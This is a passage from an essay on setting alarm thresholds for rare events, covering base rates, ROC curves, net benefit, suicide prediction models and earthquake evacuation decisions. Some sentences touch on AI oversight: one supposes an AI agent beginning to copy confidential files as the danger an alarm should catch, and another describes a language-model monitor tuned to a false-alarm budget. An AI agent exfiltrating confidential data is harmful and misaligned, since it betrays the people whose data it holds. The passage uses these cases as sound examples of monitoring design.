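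One way around both obstacles is to predict a more common outcome, such as self-harm instead of suicide. But the common outcome may be a poor guide to the rare one, since most people who think about suicide don't die by it. Fanshawe and Fazel also argue that raising a patient's estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be useful if it prompts a response that takes few resources, such as a safety plan.

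### What a run of false alarms proves

Suppose 1 alarm in 100 is true. The chance that the next hundred alarms are all false is 0.99^100, or 37%. To have a 95% chance of at least one true alarm, the operator has to wait for about 300 alarms. If 1 alarm in 1,000 is true, the operator has to wait for about 3,000. These figures assume the alarms are independent. If one harmless fault sets off fifty alarms, the operator learns little more about the indicator from them than from a single alarm.

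A run of false alarms is still some evidence that an indicator doesn't work. An operator might start out thinking that an indicator is equally likely to have a PPV of 1% or to never give a true alarm. After 100 false alarms in a row, the operator should put the chance that the PPV is 1% at 27%, and after 300, at about 5%.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an online essay, tells of a boy who repeatedly warns his village of a 5% chance of a wolf. After two false alarms the villagers stop coming, and the third time there is a wolf. If the boy's figure was right, there was a 90% chance that the first two warnings would both be false alarms, so the villagers had learned almost nothing about his reliability. Sixty false alarms in a row, however, would have had only about a 5% chance, and would have given the villagers good reason to think his figure was too high.

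False alarms also limit how high the base rate can be, but only for events that the indicator can detect. Suppose that 300,000 cases produce 3,000 alarms, and investigators establish that all of them are false. By the rule of three, true alarms occur in at most about 1 case in 100,000. The rate of true alarms is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so if the sensitivity is 0.95, the base rate is at most about 1 in 95,000, but if the sensitivity is 0.3, it could be as high as about 1 in 30,000. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the event hardly ever happens or the indicator usually misses it.

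### When the alarm prevents the event

An operator who scores alarms by what happened afterwards can also count true alarms as false, as in the earlier example of the reinforced levee. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

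An effective response to alarms lowers an indicator's measured PPV, because alarms followed by a prevented event are counted as false. Suppose that the event would follow 10 of 1,000 alarms if nobody acted, giving a measured PPV of 1%. If the response prevents nine of those ten events, the measured PPV falls to 0.1%, although the indicator is as good as before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* therefore treats a decline in a model's measured performance after doctors start using it as a possible sign of benefit.

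A good record of predictions can also be misleading. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a predicted chance of 9% doesn't get the machine and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When the developers update the model with such deaths, the predicted chance of survival for similar patients falls to zero.

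Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use a model or not, then comparing their patients' outcomes. No such trial could include enough catastrophes to be informative. Investigators can instead check whether the danger was present when each alarm sounded, for example whether an AI agent had begun to copy confidential files. Without such evidence, anyone can defend a useless indicator by claiming that each false alarm averted a disaster. Recording how often people acted on the alarms also helps. If people ignored most of the alarms and no harm followed, prevention can't explain the indicator's poor record.

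### Whether unreliable probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable for governments to use. They point to a late 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The specialist forecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of their estimates were close to zero.

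A forecaster's record can't settle such a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

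Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or make forecasts about it. They set aside most reasons why the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that the uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies should do good in that case too.

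Their argument is a strong reason not to base policy on a single estimate, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. A decision-maker can also avoid choosing an estimate by working out how likely an alarm must be to be true before an action is worth taking. In the example above, the PPV was somewhere between 0.00015% and 1.9%. If a quick look at the logs is worthwhile whenever the chance of a true alarm exceeds 0.0001%, the operator should look every time, whichever base rate is right. If shutting down the whole system is worthwhile only above 5%, a single alarm never justifies it. The disputed base rate matters only for actions that become worthwhile at a probability between 0.00015% and 1.9%.

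## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

How probable a danger must be before an action is worth taking depends on how much loss the action causes when it is needless and how much it prevents when the danger is real. An operator who can estimate both, even roughly, can work out how strong the evidence must be before the indicator raises an alarm.

### The break-even probability

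Let C be the cost of acting when there is no event, such as the output lost when engineers shut down a plant for nothing. Let B be the net gain from acting when the event is real, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of the action. If the event has probability p, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, the average gain is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

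This is zero when p / (1 − p) equals C / B, so acting breaks even when the odds of the event are C to B. As a probability:

break-even probability = C / (C + B)

If a needless shutdown costs $10,000 and a timely one saves $10 million, B is 1,000 times C. The engineers should then shut the plant down whenever the probability of the event is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

B is easy to overestimate, because responses can fail. Suppose the event would do harm L, the response costs K whether or not the event is real, and the response prevents the harm in a share e of the true cases. Then C is K, B is e × L − K, and the break-even probability is K / (e × L). If the response works half as often, the event must be twice as probable to justify it, and a response that never works is not justified at any probability. B also shrinks if responders ignore the alarm, and for a catastrophe L may be too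 large or too disputed to put a figure on. Later sections cover both problems.

The base rate doesn't appear in the formula for how likely the event must be to justify an alarm. An operator needs it to estimate how likely the event is after a reading.

### The ROC curve

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains thresholds using eye pressure, which tends to be higher in people with glaucoma. In its illustrative figures, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the threshold within this range catches more glaucoma but also flags more normal eyes.

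A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every such trade-off for an indicator. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A threshold too high for any case to reach gives the bottom left corner, where there are no alarms. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until every case raises an alarm.

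Kaivanto and Steel (2019) draw the curve for a hypothetical medical test in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. The test's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both healthy and sick people, and the average for sick people is two standard deviations higher. With a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the healthy average, the test catches 31% of sick people and flags about 1% of healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 standard deviation above the healthy average raises these figures to 84% and 16%, and lowering it to 0.5 below raises them to 99% and 69%.

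Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The area for Kaivanto and Steel's test is 92%. Because the area depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, it can't show where to set the threshold or how many alarms will be true.

The slope of the curve is more useful for that purpose. It is the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false positive rate when an operator lowers the threshold slightly. The change affects only cases with scores right at the threshold, so the slope equals the likelihood ratio of that score, which is how many times as often true events get it as harmless cases do. In the glaucoma example, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about 1/2 at a pressure of 20. An alarm's likelihood ratio covers all the scores above the threshold,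 so it is usually higher than the ratio at the threshold.

### The optimal slope

Swets and colleagues also compare two thresholds for reading mammograms. The stricter one catches 80 of 100 cancers and flags 20 of 100 women without cancer. The more lenient one catches 95 and flags 50. If equal numbers of women had and didn't have cancer, the lenient threshold would add 2 false alarms for each extra cancer it found. If 1% had cancer, it would add 198. For an event with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same change in detection and false-alarm rates would add about 200,000 false alarms for each extra event detected.

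The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate as well as the costs. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a formula for it in 1954, in work on detecting electronic signals. As Swets and colleagues state it, the average payoff is highest at the point on the ROC curve where the slope is:

(1 − b) / b × (benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a true alarm + cost of a miss)

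Here b is the base rate. The top of the second fraction is the difference between silence and an alarm when the case is harmless, which is C. The bottom is the difference between an alarm and silence when the event is real, which is B. So:

optimal slope = (1 − b) / b × C / B

The break-even rule leads to the same threshold. After a reading, the odds of the event are the prior odds, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. An alarm is worth raising when these odds are at least C / B, so the threshold is the score whose likelihood ratio is (1 − b) / b × C / B. A score's likelihood ratio is also the slope of the curve at that score, so the two rules agree as long as higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios.

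If the two errors are equally bad, the optimal slope is 2 at a base rate of one third and 99,999 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Swets and colleagues write that the thresholds people use in practice have slopes between about 1/5 and 5, so the second slope is far outside that range.

A tenfold rise in the base rate lowers the optimal slope almost as much as a tenfold rise in B does. Two people who agree about the costs can therefore still want very different thresholds if they disagree about the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel think philosophers of science have overlooked this. Many philosophers argue that scientists should demand stronger evidence for a claim when a mistake would do more harm, but they discuss the chances of the two errors and hardly ever mention base rates.

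### An example with normal scores

Suppose the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution, and the scores of true events have the same spread but an average three standard deviations higher. The area under this indicator's ROC curve is then 98%.

For a score x standard deviations above the harmless average, the likelihood ratio is the height of the event curve divided by the height of the harmless curve, which works out at e^(3x − 4.5). Setting this equal to the optimal slope S and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

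x = (ln S + 4.5) / 3

If B is 1,000 times C, S is about 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and the best threshold is 3.04. The table gives results for four values of B / C, with alarms counted per million cases, 10 of which are true events.

| B / C | Break-even probability | Best threshold | Events caught | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.34 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% |
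| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.04 | 49% | 4.9 | 1,200 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.27 | 77% | 7.7 | 11,700 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.50 | 93% | 9.3 | 66,800 | 0.014% |

When B equals C, the best threshold is the one that classifies the most cases correctly. Two-thirds of its alarms are true, but it misses 99% of the events. As B rises relative to C, it becomes worth accepting many more false alarms to catch more of the events. Moving from the second row to the third catches 2.8 more events per million cases and adds about 10,500 false alarms, or roughly 3,700 for each extra event. That is worthwhile if preventing an event is worth 10,000 needless responses, but not if it is worth only 1,000. A well-chosen threshold can therefore have a PPV of 0.07%.

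Kaivanto and Steel suggest also working backwards from a threshold that people already use to the values that would justify it. Suppose a manager insists that at least half of this indicator's alarms be true. The threshold would have to be about 5.08, where the indicator catches less than 2% of events. That threshold is optimal only if B is about twice C. The rule therefore has the same effect as believing that preventing a catastrophe is worth only about two needless responses, which the manager may not believe.

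An operator who is unsure of the base rate can use the same table. If B is 10,000 times C but the base rate is 1 in 1,000,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the best threshold is in the second row rather than the third. Each tenfold change in the base rate moves the best threshold by about 0.77 standard deviations.

The results also depend heavily on how far apart the two groups of scores are, which nobody can measure well for an event that has never happened. If true events scored an average of two standard deviations above harmless cases instead of three, the best threshold for a B / C of 1,000 would catch only about 10% of true events, with a PPV of 0.2%.

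### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in 2006 to compare medical prediction models by their consequences. It counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, after weighting each false alarm by its relative cost:

net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × C / B

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases. The weight C / B is the break-even odds, so an analyst who can't put a value on each outcome separately only has to judge how many needless responses one true alarm is worth.

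Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. In the second row of the table, the indicator's net benefit is 4.9 − 1.2, or about 3.7 true alarms per million cases. Acting on every case would catch all 10 events, but the false alarms would offset the benefit of 1,000 true alarms, for a net benefit of about −990. In the last row, acting on every case has a net benefit of almost zero because the break-even probability has fallen to the base rate. If B were higher still, acting on every case would be better than doing nothing, and the indicator would mainly serve to identify cases that people could safely leave alone.

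Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is above the break-even probability, but a threshold that meets this condition may still be far from the best one. If B is 1,000 times C, an operator could lower the threshold from 3.04 to 2.45 before the PPV fell to the break-even probability of 0.1%. The share of events caught would rise from 49% to 71%, but the net benefit would fall from 3.7 to zero. Per million cases, the lower threshold would catch 2.2 more events and add about 5,900 false alarms. Only about 0.04% of the extra alarms would be correct, which is well below the break-even probability.

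The same thing can happen with real patients. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, tested a model on 126,800 discharges from American veterans' hospitals. The 5% of discharges with the highest predicted risk included 45% of those followed by suicide within 180 days, with a PPV of 1.6%. The top 10% included 79%, with a PPV of 1.4%, and the top 20% included 91%, with a PPV of 0.8%.

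By these figures, only about 25 of the 12,680 discharges between the top 10% and the top 20% were followed by suicide, or 0.2%. Suppose a follow-up programme breaks even at a probability of 0.5%. Offering it to the top 10% would give a net benefit of 118 true alarms. Extending it to the top 20% would reduce that to about 80, even though the PPV for the whole top 20% is 0.8%, which is above the break-even probability.

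The figures are better as an illustration than as evidence about this model, because they conflict with the 64% area under the ROC curve that Yang and colleagues report. A model that catches 79% of events at a false positive rate of about 10% must catch at least 79% at every higher rate, so the area must be at least 71%.

### The dispute over suicide prediction models

Psychiatrists and statisticians have argued for years about whether a PPV of 1% or less makes a suicide prediction model useless. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed such models when several large American health systems were developing them. *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that most models had a PPV of about 1% or lower for death by suicide. Simulations suggested that the models would flag a very large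 number of people who would not die by suicide. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models had limited practical ability to predict suicide, and urged health-care leaders to weigh these limitations before using the models.

In *Pokorny's complaint* (2017), Nielssen, Wallace and Large had already made a similar case against risk assessment in general. They cited a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They wrote that all later prospective studies had found much the same, and argued that mental health services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

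Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide prediction models*, agreed that the existing tools were suboptimal, but replied that a tool's usefulness depends on its net benefit, not its PPV. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, developed this argument, pointing out that no single threshold suits every decision. For example, a doctor might require a higher predicted risk before admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home. A low PPV may also do little harm if the intervention is safe and has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths.

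Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that the predicted probabilities have to be accurate. If patients with a predicted risk of 1% actually have a risk of 0.1%, comparing the prediction with a break-even probability can lead to the wrong decision. The agreement between predicted and observed risks is called calibration, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that work on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked it. Their article defends OxSATS, a suicide risk calculator that Fazel helped develop and one of the few tools whose developers checked calibration.

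#### How high the PPV has to be

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculated the PPV that a model would need for its use to be cost-effective. The study simulated American adults with a primary care doctor. Each patient the model flagged would be assessed in person and then offered one of two interventions: a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a course of talking therapy. An intervention counted as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health). The table gives the study's assumptions and the accuracy required at 95% specificity.

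| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Health-care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Required sensitivity | 17% | 36% |
| Required PPV for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Required PPV for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15%, rounded to 0.2% |

The two PPVs for each intervention describe the same group of patients. Ross and colleagues assumed that 8.8% of attempts are fatal, so in a group where 0.8% attempt suicide, about 0.07% die. A model can therefore seem eleven times worse only because its critics count deaths instead of attempts.

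These requirements are consistent with the formula K / (e × L). When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed effect of the safety plan and calls, the required PPV for attempts doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%. The required PPV stayed at about 0.8% when they halved or doubled the population's average risk.

Doctors already act on probabilities this low. Ross and colleagues note that American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds a threshold between 0.6% and 2%. At least 98% of the patients just above that threshold would not have had a stroke that year even without treatment.

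Ross and colleagues then looked at three existing models, which had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at a specificity of 95%. All three sensitivities exceed the 17% needed for the safety plan and calls, but only the highest exceeds the 36% needed for CBT. Kessler, a co-author of the study, had led the development of the model with the lowest sensitivity.

The result depends on the value placed on a year of life. If the health system would pay only $50,000 for one, the sensitivity required for the safety plan and calls rises to 57%, which none of the three models reaches. The required sensitivity is also uncertain at $150,000, with a 95% interval from 7% to 37%.

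#### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies covering 35 million records, and concluded that the models were not accurate enough to screen people or decide who gets treatment. The pooled likelihood ratios were between about 6 and 10. In a general population where 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, 0.06% to 0.10% of the people flagged by a model with such a ratio would die by suicide that year.

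These PPVs fall on either side of the 0.07% that Ross and colleagues require for the safety plan and calls, and below the 0.15% they require for CBT. However, Ross and colleagues assumed a suicide rate about 50% higher than 0.01%, which would raise the PPVs. Comparing sensitivities avoids this difference. In the studies that followed patients over time, the pooled sensitivity for suicide was 45% at a specificity of 95%, which exceeds the requirement for both interventions. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't refute the cost calculation, although it reaches the opposite conclusion from the same kind of figures.

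There are good reasons to distrust the figures. Spittal and colleagues judged only 3 of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias, and the 95% interval for the suicide models' likelihood ratio runs from 3.8 to 21.9. At a specificity of 95%, the ratio must be at least about 7 to justify offering CBT, so the models may not be accurate enough.

Spittal and colleagues also reply to Ross and colleagues that, at the thresholds in the simulation, a model misses more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves, and those people would not receive an intervention that might have helped them. How much this matters depends on what care patients would get without the model. If primary care patients would otherwise get no intervention, those the model misses are no worse off. But if a hospital that already offers follow-up care to everyone starts withholding it from patients with low scores, each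 miss can do harm.

The cost calculation supports the critics when the patients are people treated in hospital for self-harm. About 16% of them harm themselves again within a year. The pooled results imply that a negative prediction multiplies the odds by about 0.6, which lowers the risk to about 10%, still far above the 1.7% at which CBT becomes cost-effective in Ross and colleagues' simulation. The simulation's population and outcome differ from these, but the gap is large enough that a low score would be a poor reason to withhold treatment. Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs-based assessment and effective aftercare for all these patients.

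Some programmes need too many staff for a hospital to offer them to everyone. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) considers one such programme, intensive follow-up for veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals. About 3 in 1,000 of these discharges are followed by suicide within a year, compared with 12 in 1,000 among the 5% with the highest risk predicted by a model. If the programme had places for only 5% of patients, choosing them with the model would reach about four times as many people who would otherwise die by suicide as choosing them at random.

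Models for mental health outpatients can also exceed the required PPVs. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a study of electronic health records, 5.4% of the patients in the top 5% by predicted risk attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. Both figures exceed the PPVs Ross and colleagues require for CBT, but these patients were already seeing mental health specialists, so they had a higher risk than most primary care patients.

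#### Whether the interventions work

The defenders have shown that a PPV below 1% doesn't by itself make a model useless, but not that using one prevents suicides. Ross and colleagues took the 17% reduction for follow-up contact and the 53% reduction for CBT from meta-analyses of nine and ten trials, respectively. Most of the evidence came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Someone a model flags from medical records may respond differently to a phone call about suicide.

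In 2021, Ross and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well the interventions worked for outpatients identified this way, though a trial was in progress. They thought it was too early to introduce any particular model on a large scale and recommended pilot studies. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured how any suicide prediction model affected patients' outcomes.

Even for emergency patients, the benefit of follow-up contact is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 3% to a 29% reduction in attempts. If the true reduction were 3%, the required PPV for attempts would be about 4.5% instead of 0.8%. The existing models that Ross and colleagues examined had PPVs for attempts of 2% to 6%, so only some would meet that threshold. If the calls didn't help the people a model flags, they wouldn't be justified even if the model were always right.

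## When the loss is catastrophic and its cost is disputed

Health economists can price a phone call or a course of therapy, and many health systems have a working figure for the value of a year of life. But reasonable people may disagree by a factor of a thousand about the cost of a catastrophe that could destroy a city or kill everyone. They may still agree about when to act, because an indicator leads to the same decisions over a wide range of costs. If the cost falls outside that range, the indicator's readings should not affect the decision.

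### The range in which an indicator matters

An indicator can change a decision only if its user would act after an alarm but not after silence. The break-even probability must therefore lie between the probability of a catastrophe after silence and its probability after an alarm.

For the detector in the first table, the probability of a true event is about 1 in 2 million when there is no alarm and 1 in 1,050 when there is one. Let B be the net gain from a timely response and C the cost of a needless one. The detector can change a decision only if B is between about 1,050 and 2 million times C. The table compares three policies by their net benefit, measured in true alarms per million cases, when 10 of those cases are true events.

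| B / C | Never act | Act on the detector's alarms | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −90 | −9,990 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 8.5 | −90 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

In the first row, even an alarm doesn't justify acting. In the last row, the operator should act whatever the detector shows. Following the detector would avoid about 990,000 needless responses per million cases but miss half an event on average, and at that ratio missing half an event is as bad as 5 million needless responses.

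Between these extremes, the operator should act only when the detector raises an alarm. Two people who put B at 10,000 and a million times C should therefore make the same decisions, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The detector helps most when B is about 100,000 times C, where always acting is no better than never acting.

Lowering the detector's false positive rate extends the bottom of the range. At a tenth of the current rate, an alarm would justify acting once B exceeded about 105 times C. Raising the sensitivity extends the top. An increase from 0.95 to 0.995 would hardly change the PPV, but the detector would remain useful until B reached about 20 million times C. For very large losses, the rate of misses can matter more than the rate of false alarms.

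These limits assume a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold can keep an indicator useful at higher stakes, but more and more cases will then set off an alarm. With the normally distributed scores from the previous section, the best threshold for a B / C of 1 billion would raise an alarm for about 94% of harmless cases.

### Unlimited losses

If someone treats the loss as infinite, B is infinite too and the break-even probability is zero. Any chance of the event then justifies any precaution that might prevent it, and neither the base rate nor the indicator affects the decision. Blaise Pascal argued similarly for religious belief in the seventeenth century, saying that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice.

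Treating a catastrophic loss as infinite justifies too much. A precaution with one chance in a trillion of preventing the loss has an infinite expected benefit, and so does one that works half the time, so expected value gives no reason to prefer the better one. The same reasoning would also justify spending everything on the first danger anyone mentioned, leaving nothing for the others.

One reply is to put a finite value on the loss, as analysts already do for natural disasters. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) proposed combining eruption forecasts with cost-benefit analysis to decide when to evacuate the areas around Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei, two volcanoes near Naples. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates such thresholds for the volcanic field under Auckland in New Zealand. A one-month evacuation breaks even at a 0.28% probability of volcanic impact if a life is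 valued at NZ$4.46 million, and at 0.68% if it is valued at NZ$1.8 million. People who disagree about which figure to use can still agree on the decision below 0.28% or above 0.68%, so they need to settle the value of a life only for probabilities in between. The length of the evacuation matters about as much, because a three-month evacuation costs three times as much, which raises the thresholds to 0.83% and 2.0%.

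The same calculation works for human extinction, although its inputs are far less certain. Suppose the annual probability is 1 in 100,000, the detector gives one reading a year, and 8 billion lives are worth $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total. A precaution that would certainly prevent extinction is then worth up to about $4 billion in a year without an alarm and up to about $7.6 trillion in a year with one. If the precaution costs less than $4 billion a year, it should be permanent, so the detector matters only if the precaution costs more.

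This reply depends on people agreeing about how large the loss is. The calculation counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations might multiply the loss by a thousand, and permanent precautions costing up to $4 trillion a year would then be worthwhile. If the loss is finite, the indicator still matters for some actions, but people can still disagree about which ones.

### The harm that precautions do

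Precautions can themselves do harm, which belongs in C. Patients may die during a hospital evacuation, and a pause in AI development could delay useful medicines. Counting these harms raises the break-even probability, but they are negligible if the loss from the catastrophe is large enough.

Some precautions, however, can cause the catastrophe itself, as when a false warning of a nuclear attack provokes a real war. Let q be the chance that a needless response causes the loss L. Using K for the cost of the response and e for the share of true events it prevents, as before:

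C = K + q × L

B = e × L − K

As L grows, K matters less and C / B approaches q / e, which doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If a response always works but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe when nothing is wrong, B can never be more than 10,000 times C, however bad the catastrophe is. That ratio is within the detector's range, so the operator should respond to alarms but not keep the response in place permanently. If q were above about 1 in 1,050, even an alarm wouldn't justify the response.

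This reply works however large the loss is, but only for precautions that could cause a comparable disaster. The chance q that a precaution does so may also be as hard to estimate as the base rate, since people have rarely or never seen it happen.

### Matching cheap actions to weak evidence

A weak alarm can justify a cheap action even when it can't justify an expensive one, and earthquake forecasters depend on this. Douglas and Azarbakht (2020), in *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, report that the hazard has risen as much as a thousandfold shortly before a large earthquake, but that the probability of a damaging earthquake within days or weeks generally stays below 5%. They describe several actions that the risk analyst Gordon Woo considered for Emilia in northern Italy in June 2012, a month after destructive earthquakes there. The last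 column of the table gives the break-even probability, which is the action's cost divided by the loss it avoids.

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Restock emergency supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
| Remove the stocks from a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20,000,000 | 0.1% |

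A forecast of 0.3% would justify restocking the supplies and emptying the petrochemical complex, but not bringing in more firefighters. The most expensive action has the lowest break-even probability because it would avoid by far the largest loss. Whether an action is cheap therefore has to be judged relative to the harm it would prevent.

Douglas and Azarbakht mapped where in Europe such actions would be worth their cost before a large earthquake. They found that actions costing less than 1% of the loss avoided would be worthwhile in the more earthquake-prone parts of the Mediterranean. In northern Europe, actions would rarely be worthwhile unless they were very cheap or seismic activity had risen enormously. Their estimates leave out indirect costs, such as lasting damage to businesses, and the cost of running the forecasting system. They note that disaster is much more likely after a flood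 or hurricane warning, which can justify even an evacuation.

### Whether to evacuate L'Aquila

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake hit the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people. Smaller earthquakes had shaken the area for three months. People later recognised them as foreshocks, but at the time nobody could tell whether a larger earthquake would follow. After a moderate earthquake, the chance of another at least as large is about 2% to 5%, according to *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009).

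In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) asked whether the evidence available before the main earthquake would have justified an evacuation. They combined a forecast based on how earthquakes cluster, information about local soil and buildings, and a model of casualties, then compared the resulting risk with the cost of evacuation. The foreshocks had raised the probability of a large earthquake substantially, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings. Van Stiphout and colleagues concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and that future measures should concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

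In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) reached a different answer by changing the forecast. The b value describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. At a b value of 1, the usual level around L'Aquila, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. In the last week before the main earthquake, the b value was 0.66, so they became only about 4.6 times rarer with each unit. Over the five units from magnitude 1.3, the smallest counted, to magnitude 6.3, this difference multiplies the expected number of large earthquakes by about 50.

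Just before the main earthquake, two standard clustering models gave daily probabilities of 0.005% and 0.01%, while the forecast that allowed for the falling b value gave 0.45%. Gulia and colleagues put the normal daily probability at 0.002%, but this seems to be a misprint for 0.0002%, because they also estimate that such an earthquake happens about once in 1,200 years and describe 0.45% as more than 1,000 times the normal level. A rise from 0.0002% to 0.45% is about 2,000-fold, but it still left a more than 99% chance that no such earthquake would happen that day.

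Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuation is worthwhile when a person's daily risk of death exceeds 1 in 20,000. They applied this to people in the most vulnerable buildings, such as those with dry stone or mud walls, assuming 80% of the occupants would be inside. Three days before the earthquake, the risk was high enough to justify evacuating them at $50 a day.

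A rough calculation, which ignores earthquakes of other sizes, shows how much the result depended on the forecast. At a daily earthquake probability of 0.45%, a $50 evacuation is worth its cost if the earthquake would otherwise kill at least about 1.1% of the people in these buildings. At 0.01%, it would have to kill about half of them. This difference explains how two cost-benefit analyses of the same evacuation could disagree.

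The later result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Gulia and colleagues tested the forecast on a sequence they knew had ended in disaster. If the b value also falls in many swarms that don't lead to a large earthquake, the true probability after such a fall is lower than 0.45%. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs testing on other sequences, including those without a large earthquake, and then on future ones.

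### A fixed budget of false alarms

The L'Aquila analysts could put a number on each loss. When people can't agree on the size of the losses, they can instead decide how many false alarms they will accept and catch as many true events as possible within that limit. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that raising an alarm for the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many events as any other rule with the same false positive rate.

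Each score that triggers an alarm adds to both the false positive rate and the detection rate, and its likelihood ratio is the amount of detection gained per unit of false positive rate. The operator therefore detects the most by starting with the scores that have the highest ratios and stopping when the false positive rate reaches its limit. If higher scores always have higher ratios, this just means lowering the threshold until the rate reaches that limit.

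An operator who limits the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm can set the threshold using harmless cases alone, without a base rate or a value for the loss. Schirmer and colleagues studied a language-model monitor that works this way, keeping false alarms below a set share of safe outputs. The limit has to suit the number of cases screened, because false alarms rise in proportion to it.

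The next table applies several budgets to the normally distributed scores from the previous section. The last column gives the B / C that would make each threshold optimal at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| False alarms allowed per million cases | Threshold | Events caught | Implied B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.72 | 24% | about 130 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 46% | about 850 |
| 10,000 | 2.33 | 75% | about 8,400 |
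| 100,000 | 1.28 | 96% | about 190,000 |

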